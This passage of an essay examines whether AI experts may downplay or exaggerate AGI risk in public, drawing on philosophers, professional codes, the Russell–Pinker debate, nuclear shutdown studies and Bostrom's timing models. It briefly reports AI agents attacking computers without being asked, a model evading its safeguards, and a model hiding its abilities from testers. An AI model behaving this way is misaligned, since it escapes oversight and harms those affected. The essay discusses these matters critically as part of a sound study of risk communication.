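Stephen John, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, has a more modest argument that relies less on secrecy. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He starts from the way people learn from experts whose work they cannot check. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out the two premises that John thinks such people implicitly rely on:

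- The sociological premise: institutions work in such a way that the best explanation of why scientists make a claim is that it meets scientific standards for accepting claims.
- The epistemological premise: if a claim meets those standards, I should accept it too.

Neither premise is about what the scientist privately believes, so John infers that sincerity matters less than people suppose. A member of a scientific panel may properly announce the panel's conclusion while personally doubting it, because the public needs to know what the evidence supports, not what one member thinks.

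John argues against openness on the grounds that many people have a naive picture of science, so a glimpse of how scientists really work may make them reject sound results. In 2009, for example, somebody published private emails in which a climate scientist mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". This sounded like fraud but was not. Moore replies that few people judge such evidence alone. Most rely on journalists, campaigners or parliamentary inquiries to study it for them, as several inquiries did with the emails. That is a reason to give outsiders time and access.

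John argues against honesty with the example of a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep. The villagers will come only if they think there are several wolves, so the shepherd shouts that a pack is attacking. This is false, but it gets the villagers to believe something true and important, that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", the opposite of misleading. Economists do something similar, according to the economist Dani Rodrik, whom Moore quotes. They disagree in seminars about the effects of trade agreements, but in public they leave out their doubts so as not to "provide ammunition to the barbarians".

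Carrie Figdor, a philosopher and former journalist, objects that the shepherd is still manipulating the villagers, even if for a good purpose. The shepherd could also shout "Wolf!", which is true. Moore adds that well-leading cannot work if the audience knows about it, and that it helps only experts whom people already trust. Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so those leaders would be especially unwise to try it.

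John's argument in *Scientific deceit* (2018) doesn't justify calming people about AGI. He would replace the duty of honesty with a rule against "wishful speaking", which he defines as making a claim that is not well established by the relevant scientific standards, because of the benefits of people believing it, whether or not it is true. His example is an epidemiologist who calls a vaccine safe without enough evidence, so that parents will vaccinate their children. An expert who says "There is no realistic chance that AI will wipe us out" to keep people calm is doing the same thing, since nobody has established that the chance is negligible.

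John's defence of the insincere spokesperson applies to the 2009 AAAI panel. David McAllester could properly have reported that most members doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, while personally thinking that nobody should dismiss one. But the panel would still have lacked evidence.

### Could the experts defend it in public?

Immanuel Kant, writing in 1795, took almost the opposite view to Sidgwick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains Kant's principle that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its "maxim", the rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. Kant thought that if a plan would fail once people knew about it, or if everyone would be bound to oppose it, this must be because it threatened them with injustice. A plan can pass this test and still be unjust, because a tyrant with enough soldiers can announce an unjust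 plan and still carry it out.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that the principles governing a society should be ones that all its members could know about and accept, each knowing that the others accepted them too. He called this condition publicity. Rawls had basic institutions in mind, not what experts say in interviews. Still, if experts are to decide what everyone else may know about a danger to their lives, people should be able to examine that arrangement before they live under it.

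Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) turned the idea into practical advice for anyone tempted to lie. Fullinwider describes her reasoning in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. Everyone benefits when people usually tell the truth, since otherwise no one could rely on a textbook or a bus timetable. A liar takes advantage of this trust without helping to maintain it. So there is a strong presumption against lying, though a good enough reason can overcome it.

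Bok would have Ruth look first for a truthful alternative, then weigh the benefits and harms of the lie, including the harm to trust in general. If Ruth still wanted to lie, she should ask whether reasonable people would accept her reasons. She shouldn't just imagine their answers, because liars easily convince themselves that they are acting for a good cause, and the people they deceive rarely agree. Bok wanted people in Ruth's position to consult others with different outlooks and allegiances, so Ruth should ask a nurse, a trade union official and someone who thinks AGI is science fiction, rather than the researcher at the next desk.

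Ruth would probably not get past the first step. She could say, "I think there's a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, most of my colleagues think it's less likely, and governments still have time to act." This is true and calmer than much of what people read about AI.

Bok also argued that lies take power away from those who hear them, because people can't choose well between options they don't know they have. Giving every person a veto over every risk would rule out even cars, but people exposed to a risk have a strong claim to help decide whether to take it. AI experts have no special knowledge of how to weigh other people's hopes against their fears, and an expert who hides the danger makes that decision for them. For example, a woman with an incurable illness might want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, while her healthy sister with two small children might want them to wait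 ten years.

Some patients don't want to know their prognosis, and a doctor can ask each patient whether they do, but an expert on television can't ask everyone in the country whether they want to hear about AI. The people who would rather not hear about it have no right to keep the information from everyone else.

### Wrong, or only fragile?

If an association of AI researchers openly announced that it would understate its estimate of the risk whenever it thought the truth would alarm the public, the policy would fail at once, because people would stop believing its reassurances, including the honest ones.

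Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers are worried about a catastrophe and the other 50 see almost no danger. If they are all honest, only the second group will say that there is no realistic chance of catastrophe, so anyone who hears this knows that the speaker is not worried. If half of the worried researchers start lying, 75 people will say it, and one in three of them will be worried. If all the worried researchers lie, all 100 will say it, and listeners won't be able to tell from it who is worried. Researchers who honestly see almost no danger will then be unable to reassure the public by saying so.

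Singer has had a similar problem. The economist Bryan Caplan debated him and noticed that he now suggested giving about 10% of one's income to charity, although he had once argued that people should give away everything they didn't need. After reading the 2010 defence of secrecy, Caplan concluded in the blog post *Singer and the Noble Lie* that Singer was almost certainly pretending to be moderate for the greater good. One reader replied that Singer had only changed his emphasis. Singer may well have been sincere, but he would find it hard to convince Caplan of that after defending this kind of secrecy in print.

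A defender of secrecy could answer that this shows only that the policy is fragile, since plenty of innocent plans also fail if people announce them. Police can't tell a gang the date of a raid, for example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher David Luban argues that a plan's failure when made public is a sign of injustice only if the people who frustrate it have morally good reasons for doing so. Gangsters who flee a raid lack such reasons, but if experts announce that they will deceive the public about a threat to people's lives, people have morally good reasons to stop believing them.

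People can keep the details of a plan secret and still defend the general rule behind it in public. Police can openly defend a rule that lets them raid criminals without warning, and most people would accept a rule that lets friends deceive them for a week before a birthday. British theatres and railway stations have used a coded announcement asking for "Inspector Sands" to tell staff about a possible fire without alarming the public. Many people know about the code and few object, because staff check for a fire within minutes and evacuate the building if they find one. A rule that lets experts hide a danger for years while companies keep increasing it is much harder to defend to the people at risk.

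A weakness of Kant's test is that nobody has settled how general the rule should be. "Do whatever has the best consequences" sounds acceptable when stated publicly, but it might permit almost any lie. A rule that included the date of a just raid would fail, even though the raid was just. A sensible compromise is to state the rule precisely enough for people to see what others might do to them under it. By this standard, "experts may communicate responsibly" is too vague, but "experts may tell you that they are not worried when they are" is specific enough.

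A policy that fails once it is announced isn't necessarily wrong, but a policy of misleading the public to keep it calm would fail because people would justifiably object to it. A utilitarian can still imagine a single lie that would be right because it was hugely beneficial and perfectly secret. A profession can't rely on that possibility, because it can't coordinate a perfect secret among thousands of people and would lose a great deal of trust if the secret got out.

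Openness might also reduce trust. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that disclosing good news raises trust in science and disclosing bad news lowers it, so scientists could gain trust by lying. The author finds this troubling and would rather teach people that science is fallible. Experiments on admitting uncertainty have been more encouraging, but a duty to be honest should not depend on them. Williams-Jones (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, argues that experts owe the public transparency whether or not it makes people more cooperative. If experts are open only while it makes people trust them, they have a reason to stop when the news is bad and people most need openness.

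### How much evidence is enough?

Experts can avoid misleading the public without saying everything they know. A complete account of AI risk would take days, and even a good summary leaves nearly everything out. Experts also have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to call something safe or dangerous, and that decision depends partly on values.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and they should require more when a mistake would be worse. A manufacturer should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

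A little arithmetic shows how much the stakes can matter. Let p be the probability that something is dangerous, and suppose that wrongly calling it safe is k times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous. The expected cost of calling it safe is then p × k, and the expected cost of calling it dangerous is 1 − p. Calling it safe is better only if

p < 1 / (1 + k)

If wrongly calling AI safe is as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ruth, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, could call AI safe only if she thought a missed catastrophe was less than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

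This does not give Ruth permission to reassure people, however bad she thinks panic would be. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), later argued that values may help a scientist decide how much evidence to require but must not take the place of evidence. Ruth's wish to keep people calm does not make AI any safer, so it gives her no reason to lower her estimate from 10% to 1%.

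The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report the probability and let other people decide what to do, without calling anything safe or dangerous. Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that scientists must still decide whether they have enough evidence to state the probability. Both were right, but Jeffrey's advice is the better guide for an interview about AGI. Two listeners may agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and still disagree about whether that is acceptable, so an expert who says only "it's safe" imposes one answer on both. John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, also doubts that scientists should let values of this kind influence what they tell the public.

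### Schneider's dilemma

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the temptation to exaggerate in a 1989 interview with the magazine *Discover*. He said scientists had to tell the whole truth, with all its doubts and qualifications, but were also human beings who wanted to prevent a disaster. That required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, with simplified, dramatic statements and little mention of doubts. He thought no formula could resolve this "double ethical bind" and that each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", though he hoped that meant "being both".

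Critics of climate science have often quoted the passage about scary scenarios without that last sentence, which makes Schneider seem to recommend dishonesty. He later complained about this. He suggested that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and back up their short interviews with longer articles and books that include the qualifications.

His hope was reasonable, but the word "balance" was unfortunate because it suggests that a scientist may trade some honesty for effect. Simplifying is usually harmless. A scientist with twenty seconds can leave out how a model works and still give a fair idea of what it predicts. But scientists could not defend a policy of leaving out doubts that would change the listener's mind. If they announced that they would hide their doubts whenever they wanted to frighten people into supporting a good law, people would start to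 ignore their warnings, just as they would ignore the reassurances of the researchers who promised to keep them calm.

The same applies to a researcher who overstates the danger of AI to get governments to act. This is wishful speaking too, and it leaves people less able to decide how much they would give up for safety.

### Emphasis, vocabulary, silence and falsehood

Experts can usually defend what they choose to emphasize. But if Ruth talks about fraud to keep viewers from thinking about catastrophe, she could hardly give that reason on air.

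John thinks scientists are as responsible for what they imply as for what they say. In ordinary life a listener can often spot a misleading remark and ask another question, but most people don't know enough about a science to do that. For this reason, he argues, the L'Aquila scientists shouldn't be excused just because their statements were literally true. John also describes how a series of true statements can create a false impression. An AI executive might say on Monday that the company tests its models before release, on Tuesday that no AI system has ever come close to wiping out humanity, and on Wednesday that few researchers think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Each statement could be accurate, but the series is deceptive if the executive chose them so that people would conclude that experts see no serious danger.

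Avoiding the word "AGI" is the easiest kind of restraint to justify. Ruth can tell anyone why she doesn't use the term, and then describe the abilities she means. But an executive who avoids it to keep people from realising what the company is building could not tell them why.

John argues that silence deceives people when they expect scientists to speak up and so take silence to mean that a claim is well established when it is not. A government adviser who leaves catastrophe out of a list of AI's main dangers may mislead a parliament, while a student who never gives interviews misleads nobody by keeping quiet about AGI. Some silences are easy to defend, such as that of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software and normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The policy works even though it is public. People can see why the team waits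 and when the wait will end, but they can see neither when an expert keeps quiet about AGI until the public is ready to hear about it.

A false statement is the hardest to justify, though not impossible. Sidgwick gives the example of a voter who lies when somebody asks how they voted in a secret ballot. Everyone could know and approve of a rule allowing this lie, since the ballot is secret so that landlords and employers can't find out how people voted. An engineer might likewise lie to a thief trying to steal a dangerous AI model. These lies protect people from someone who has no right to the information, whereas a lie told to calm the public keeps information from the people in danger.

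Parents sometimes tell their children comforting lies. If an AI researcher's six-year-old asks at bedtime whether robots are going to kill everyone, few people would blame the researcher for saying no. The child can't vote or do anything else about AI, and the researcher is responsible for her as a parent. Researchers don't have that responsibility for other adults. Some of those adults may know less about AI than the researcher does, but they run hospitals, serve on juries and elect the governments that regulate the researcher's employer.

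### Who has a duty to speak?

Professional codes include both a duty not to mislead people and a separate duty to volunteer what one knows. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computing professionals, adopted its current *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* in 2018. The code treats deliberately false or misleading claims as violations, and requires members to disclose a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties". Members must also report any signs of risks that might result in harm. If their leaders do nothing, members may need to "blow the whistle", but the code warns that careless reporting can itself do harm, so they should assess the situation first.

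The code also says members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often as people use it, or not deploy it. Another section encourages members to help the public understand computing, including its effects and limitations, and to correct misleading information respectfully.

These rules apply most clearly to systems that already exist. An engineer who sees a model evade its safeguards has found a sign of risk and must report it to someone who can act on it. The code does not clearly require every programmer with an opinion about superintelligence to publish it, but it does forbid members from calming the public with claims they don't believe, even if they mean well. The ACM can do little to enforce the code beyond disciplining or expelling members, and many AI researchers don't belong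 to it.

Special knowledge makes the duty to speak stronger, especially when the public can't get the information from anyone else. According to *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, experts who inform or advise people invite their trust, and those people are vulnerable because they know less. A professor who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% adds little by repeating what is already in the newspapers. But if an engineer who saw a model evade its safeguards keeps quiet, nobody outside the company may hear of it. Engineers also owe their employers some confidentiality, which is a good reason to go to managers or a regulator first but doesn't justify telling the public that the model is under control.

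Owning shares in an AI company does not give a layperson anything useful to say about AGI. But experts who own shares should disclose them when they speak about it, because listeners can't easily check the argument and need to know what might have influenced it. Under the ACM code, members should be forthright about conflicts of interest. Disclosure matters even when the expert is sincere because, as John's account explains, money can lead people to make claims that the evidence doesn't support. Experts who warn about AGI can have financial interests too, for example if their charity raises more money when people are frightened.

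Companies have a stronger duty to disclose risks than commentators do, because they create the risks and profit from them. A drug company has to list the side effects of its pills, and can't excuse itself by saying that patients would worry or that a journalist might have found out anyway. An AI company that thinks its next model could be catastrophic is in much the same position, except that many of the people at risk will never use the product.

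## Is avoiding a known risk itself a risky choice?

Keeping quiet about a danger can lead to deaths if the danger is real and a warning would have made people act. An expert may still feel that silence is the cautious choice, because it avoids blame for a false alarm. Giving up a risky technology can also lead to deaths, because people lose whatever good it would have done. So people who want more warnings about AGI and people who want AGI soon can accuse each other of recklessness.

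### The asteroid and the bus

Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start working on a solution. Governments would begin at once because they could not know how long the work would take. Russell also thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, because companies are already spending huge sums on making AI more capable, whereas nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars.

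Some researchers answer that superintelligence will never arrive. In the New York Times, Russell (2019) compared them to the driver of a bus carrying all of humanity, who admits to driving towards a cliff as fast as possible but promises that the bus will run out of petrol first. The comparison fits an AI researcher who helps a company to build AGI and calms the public by predicting that the company will fail, but it is unfair to researchers who doubt that anyone can build AGI and have no part in trying.

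Comparing AGI to an asteroid or a cliff assumes that AGI is dangerous. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and a driver can see a cliff, but AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 0% to 70%. The asteroid comparison is a good answer to people who say that a distant danger can wait, but it doesn't help establish whether AGI is dangerous.

### Pinker and the culture of safety

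The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks experts do harm by dwelling on AI catastrophes. He has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with the serious risks of AI, so there is no need to call attention to them. Russell answered that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out what might go wrong and finding ways to prevent it.

The two of them argued about this in 2020 on a podcast for the Future of Life Institute. Pinker supported testing AI systems thoroughly. He objected to stories in which a machine told to cure cancer gives people tumours to experiment on them, or a machine in charge of a dam floods a town because nobody told it not to. Car designers fit brakes and a steering wheel as well as aiming for speed, he said. He thought no engineer would be stupid enough to give an untested machine a single goal and control of the planet's infrastructure,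 and that a machine which ignored everything except one goal would hardly be intelligent.

Russell replied that giving the machine more goals would not solve the problem, because its designers would always leave out something that people care about. For example, nobody lists the colour of the sky among human values, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine changed it. He also doubted that testing would be enough, since Intel tested its Pentium chip extensively and still missed a fault that caused errors in some division calculations. Trying to make AI safe without mentioning why it is difficult reminded him of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

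Pinker's example of car brakes supports Russell, since cars have good brakes partly because people talked about crashes. Pinker had better reason to doubt the particular stories, which Russell said were meant as illustrations of a problem, not forecasts. But it has become harder to trust that engineers will foresee what their systems do. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

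Russell was more optimistic on the podcast than his bus analogy suggests. He did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either restrict the technology or work out how to make it safe. This is reassuring only if the people who see the warnings pass them on. Five years later he was more worried. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reports him saying that the threat "feels quite a lot closer".

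### What would justify ignoring the risk?

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed proposals for dealing with AGI in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). They argued that nobody could justify ignoring the risk completely without a confident belief in at least one of four propositions:

- AGI is very remote.
- AGI would not be a major risk even if somebody built it.
- There is very little useful work that anyone can do about it yet.
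- It would be a good thing, or at least not a bad one, if AGI surpassed humanity.

The word "confident" matters, because someone who is only 80% sure that AGI is remote still has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

Many respectable researchers were confident in 2015 that AGI was far off. That view is much harder to defend now that even cautious forecasters expect AI to outperform most professionals within the working lives of today's students.

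A person can still doubt that AGI would be a major risk, but it is hard to be confident of that when at least half of the researchers whose estimates Kauk reported put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. Whitworth reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has put it at 10%. They could all be wrong, but a confident sceptic should be able to explain why. Russell complained in 2019 that sceptics had never explained why superintelligent machines would stay under human control.

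The third proposition was more plausible when there was nothing like AGI to experiment on. Developers now test powerful models before release, for example to see whether they can hack computers or help someone make a biological weapon. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) thinks these tests are fundamentally flawed, because no finite number of them can cover every situation a model will meet, and a model clever enough to deceive its testers could hide what it can do. The tests therefore work only if the model is already trustworthy, which is what they are meant to establish. He may be right, but then researchers need to invent something better, which is useful work. Researchers might learn much more once they have a real AGI to study, so it is sensible to save some effort for later, but somebody still has to arrange in advance for the company developing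 it to stop and let them study it.

No experiment can refute the fourth proposition, because it is about values. Yampolskiy lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" among the objections people make to AI safety work. Someone who believes this can argue for it openly. But they could hardly justify telling the public not to worry while hiding this belief, since most people would consider it a very good reason to worry.

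So none of the four propositions now justifies ignoring the risk, but ignoring a risk is different from keeping quiet about it in public. A researcher could reject all four, work full-time on AI safety, and still refuse interviews because they believe talking would make matters worse.

### A worked example

Suppose some researchers are deciding whether to warn the public. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, and L the loss it would cause if nobody gave a warning. Let r be the share of that loss that a warning would avert, and C the cost of the warning, which might include needless distress and delays to useful medicines. If only the consequences matter, the researchers should warn people when

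p × r × L > C

The numbers here are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary. If p is 5%, r is 10% and L is 1,000, the expected benefit of a warning is 0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 5. If C is 3, the researchers should speak whenever p is above 3%, because at 3% the benefit is also 3.

Now suppose that a warning would also lead a rival company or government to hurry, causing an expected harm of 3. That reduces the benefit from 5 to 2, which is less than C, so the researchers should keep quiet even though they still put p at 5%.

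Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AGI is but disagree about whether to mention it. Ruth, the imaginary researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, should keep quiet if she thinks a warning would avert only 1% of the loss, because the expected benefit would be 1. Martin, who puts the chance near zero, doesn't need such an argument to keep quiet. So someone who is privately worried but wants others to say less needs evidence about whether warnings work and whether they speed up a race, rather than another survey of the probability of catastrophe.

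There isn't much evidence about whether warnings work. Whitworth reports that the head of an AI company, whom Russell would not name, told Russell that governments would not regulate AI effectively until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive apparently thought such a disaster was the best anyone could hope for, because without regulation there would be a much bigger one. Russell's examples are a small engineered pandemic and an attack that brings down communications, either of which could kill thousands or millions of people. If the executive is right, r is small for now. But warnings might still be useful, because ministers who had already heard the arguments would have a better idea of what to do after the disaster.

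A cost of 3 for the race is probably too high today, because potential competitors already know about AGI.

A company that does this calculation for itself will get a different answer from the rest of the world, because it bears much of C, in lost sales and new rules, while L falls on everybody. Well-meaning, well-informed executives can therefore conclude that silence is better for the company, even when a warning would be better for nearly everyone else.

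The formula also leaves out people's moral claim to know about dangers to their lives, which still holds when the calculation comes out slightly against telling them. Even a good reason for silence doesn't justify false reassurance, because Ruth can avoid encouraging a race by declining an interview, without telling anyone that there is no realistic chance of catastrophe.

### Deaths after nuclear shutdowns

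Some people think the larger danger is that warnings will frighten the public into giving up the benefits of AI. Mark Zuckerberg once said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Stuart Russell thought this was as odd as accusing nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. He also thought Zuckerberg's argument was backwards, because people will not get the benefits unless they deal with the risks.

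His evidence was the history of nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, many people no longer wanted it. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland later announced plans to do the same. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl.

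On the podcast, Russell said that the industry had shrunk by a factor of ten or more, which is wrong, because most existing reactors kept running. American utilities had also been cancelling reactors since the 1970s, partly because they cost too much, so the accidents were not the only cause of the slowdown.

Pinker drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He told the Future of Life Institute that the real catastrophe was the world's failure to build nuclear power stations as France had, since they would have helped a great deal with climate change. He blamed irrational fear, and said that Three Mile Island killed nobody, the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation, and Chernobyl killed a fraction of the number who die every day from burning fossil fuels. The Chernobyl comparison is right for the roughly 30 people who died soon after the explosion. It is less certain if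 one includes later cancers, which the World Health Organization thought might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to the radiation.

Economists have estimated the deaths caused by giving up nuclear power. After Fukushima, Germany immediately closed almost half of its nuclear plants and planned to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put these deaths at 1,100 a year.

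Winters reports in *The Unintended Consequences* that German reactors produced 86 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2017, compared with the 139 they would have produced without the phase-out. Hard coal made up more than half of the difference and caused about 900 of the extra deaths. The final version of the economists' study, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), gives a lower cost estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The economists concluded that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

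*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, examines Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident. Power companies replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, electricity prices rose, and people used less heating in very cold weather. The economists estimated that this led to at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014, more than the accident itself had caused.

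Nobody can identify a particular German or Japanese person who died because a reactor closed. The estimates of deaths depend on models of what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open, which is why the German figure changed so much between versions. But the basic finding that the closures led to deaths is hard to dispute, because coal smoke kills people every year and reactors very rarely do.

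Russell and Pinker can therefore both be right. Bad accidents turned people against a useful technology, and the reaction then did more harm than some of the accidents. Keeping quiet about the dangers of reactors would not have helped. Japan's nuclear industry tried that by promoting a myth of absolute safety, and all its reactors were still shut down for a time. Jarvis and colleagues recommend making sure officials and the public know how much harm air pollution does. The best remedy for an exaggerated fear of one danger may be to tell people about the danger of the alternative. An AI researcher can do the same by explaining which diseases AI might help cure as well as how it might go wrong.

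### What does delay cost?

AGI could do far more good than nuclear power, so delaying it might do more harm. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that if people could one day settle other galaxies, every year of delay would prevent an enormous number of possible lives. He still concluded that safety mattered much more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay would waste only a small part of that future, while extinction would waste all of it. By his estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

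In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does a similar calculation that counts only people who are alive today, and reaches a very different result. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might be able to cure both.

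His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, people would live for about 1,400 years on average before an accident or something similar killed them. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everybody at once. Building it then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

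which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be one in three. The formula also says only what would raise the average number of years people live, and few people want to maximise that at any risk. Bostrom observes that hardly anyone would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if they would die at once when it came up tails.

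The more useful question is how long to wait. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but about 2.5% of the people in the model (one in 40) die before they can benefit. Let P be the current chance of catastrophe, s the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the death rate now (0.025 a year) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007). In Bostrom's basic timing model, it is worth waiting as long as

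P > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If safety work halves the danger every year, s is 0.69 and the threshold is about 3.4%. If the danger starts at Ruth's 10%, people should wait about 19 months. If safety work reduces the danger by only 10% a year, s is 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%, so they should launch at once. In this model, slow progress in safety research can be a reason to launch sooner, because people die during the wait while the danger falls very little.

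Bostrom adds several complications to his analysis, such as people caring less about the distant future, or safety tests that a system might fail. In most versions, the best course is to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, since researchers would learn most by studying the real system. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

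### Who may take the gamble?

The surgery comparison fails if the operation kills everybody. When 170,000 people die in a day, other people bury them, bring up their children and continue their work. After an extinction, nobody would be left to do that, and nobody would be born later. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is dismayed that Bostrom left out future generations, because Bostrom did more than almost anyone to persuade people to care about them. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that people would quote the calculation as a general argument for speed, and that its defenders would cite the caveats whenever anyone objected. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was not his all-things-considered view, but that it might be one component of a better view and so was worth working out.

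Waiting also keeps options open, because a government can reverse a decision to delay superintelligence, but nobody can recall a superintelligence that has taken control. This argument is strong while researchers are learning quickly and weaker when they are learning nothing. Waiting also does not help people who will die in the meantime. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, since the old and the gravely ill have more reason to want an early launch. He also worries that a pause might never end, or might push the work into secret military programmes.

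This conflict makes consent important. Häggström imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, while Sam Altman has not asked eight billion people whether he may risk their lives. In Whitworth's interview, Russell demands to know who gave people the right to risk human extinction "without asking us".

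Häggström wants consent from a solid majority, given in elections where the voters understand the risk, rather than a veto for every person on Earth. This would be slow and difficult to organise, and he admits that nothing like it exists. He complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent".

People would disagree about how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% chance of extinction would not make him want to stop AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. After 35 releases, each with an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even more.

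Russell's limit is about a million times lower. He told Whitworth that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He therefore called today's AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. He did not explain how he calculated this, but a 10% risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year, which is a million times one in 100 million.

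Computer science can't determine which limit is right, so people need to know about the risk even if Bostrom's case for speed is correct. A surgeon who believes an operation is the patient's best chance still has to tell the patient that it might be fatal, and the patient may well agree to it anyway.

### Do tiny risks of enormous losses prove too much?

If the loss is large enough, p × r × L will exceed C however small p is. Pinker mocked this reasoning on the podcast by asking whether people should try to prevent the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death. The scenario is preposterous, but its probability is not exactly zero, and extinction would be so bad that the formula might justify some effort to prevent it. He worried that clever people would spend their careers on such scenarios while neglecting climate change, nuclear war and Alzheimer's disease. Russell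 replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding billions of killer gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether this was a good idea.

Häggström, who is much more worried than Pinker, also distrusts multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks should count for a lot. But if one also counts 10¹⁶ possible future people, as Bostrom once did, the figure rises to ten billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that people settle other galaxies, even a one-in-10³⁰ chance can mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Taking such numbers literally would therefore rule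 out even leaving the house.

The case for warning people about AGI does not depend on numbers like these. The median estimate in the researchers' survey was 5%, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. It does not depend on counting future generations either, since eight billion people are alive now. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a trillion can reasonably ignore the risk, but has to defend that estimate.

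One researcher's interview may avert only a billionth of the loss, but it also has very little downside and is unlikely to start a race or a panic by itself. For a fair comparison, both sides of the formula should be calculated for either a single interview or the whole profession speaking out.

### Crying wolf

If experts keep raising alarms, people may not listen when it matters. Bostrom lists this among the ways that calls for a pause could backfire. If people ignore the call and no catastrophe happens, the public could take later warnings less seriously. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have cited the episode ever since.

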